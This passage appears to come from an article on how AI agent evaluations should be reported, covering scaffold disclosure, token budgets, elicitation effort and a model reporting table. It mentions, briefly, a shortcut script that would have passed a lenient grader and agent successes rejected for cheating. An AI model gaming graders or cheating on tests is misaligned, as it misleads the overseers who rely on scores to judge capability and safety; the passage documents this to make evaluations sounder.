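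A complete card can also mislead. A company could try ten scaffolds, choose the one with which its rival does worst, and describe that one in full. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. As a partial remedy, the international network's guidance recommends that testers record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why.

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, argues that outsiders can't properly examine an evaluation whose methods, code and data stay private. It accepts that test questions may need protection, since models could otherwise learn the answers. But it calls on evaluators to publish the scaffold, the scoring method and the reasons behind the tasks, according to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026). The guide cites a finding that for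 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation has ever reported a score.

Their worked example shows why a description of the scaffold isn't enough. An agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of how a material scatters laser light, and use the fits to estimate defects in graphene. A script that skipped the fitting and read off the peak heights got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so they added a check on each fitted peak.

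The opposite error turned up in the records of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. It failed 13 of its 24 attempts. In 11 of those it produced no results file, and in the other two its fit was wrong. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model can't fit spectra, when it usually failed because it didn't deliver an answer.

The guide also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex. The gap shrank when the agents had more time per task, so the audit attributes it more to the time limit than to ability. A report that named both scaffolds but not the time limit would leave out the most likely explanation for the gap.

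### What a usable report should state

Taken together, these proposals and the network's guidance suggest what a reader needs in order to use a result. The entries on the right describe an invented test:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the decision that depends on it | Whether the model can break into a simulated company network, to decide on extra safeguards |
| The model and how it ran | Version of 3 November, served by its developer, highest reasoning setting, helpful-only |
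| Each scaffold, with its release number and any changes | The developer's product, release 2.4, unchanged; a ReAct loop with hacking tools and summaries of long histories |
| The budget, and whether more would help | 50 million tokens and about $60 per attempt, six attempts per task; score still rising at the limit |
| The elicitation work, including what failed | Three engineers for two weeks; five scaffolds tried on 12 development tasks, two kept; no fine-tuning |
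| Repairs, refusals and cheating | Nine runs repeated after a tool crashed; three refusals counted as failures; four successes rejected for cheating |
| The result and its uncertainty | 42% on 60 separate test tasks in the ReAct loop, with a 95% interval of 30 to 54%; 28% in the product |
| What the result can support, and until when | A lower bound; next test in four months, or sooner if an outside scaffold does better |

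Few published results come close to this, as McFadyen and colleagues showed when they counted missing token budgets. Most of the information is easy to provide because testers already have it in their logs. Recording failed elicitation attempts takes more discipline, since a team has to do it during the work. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a low score came after two weeks of serious effort or after an afternoon.

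Publishing everything about a test would sometimes be a mistake, because a scaffold that makes a model much better at breaking into networks would also help attackers. OpenAI's recommendations on reporting allow exceptions for security and confidentiality. A developer could publish the claim, the budget, the amount of effort and the result, and give the scaffold only to people who need to check the work. Signatories of the EU's Code already have a channel for this, because they report their assessments to the European AI Office, which must protect confidential information.
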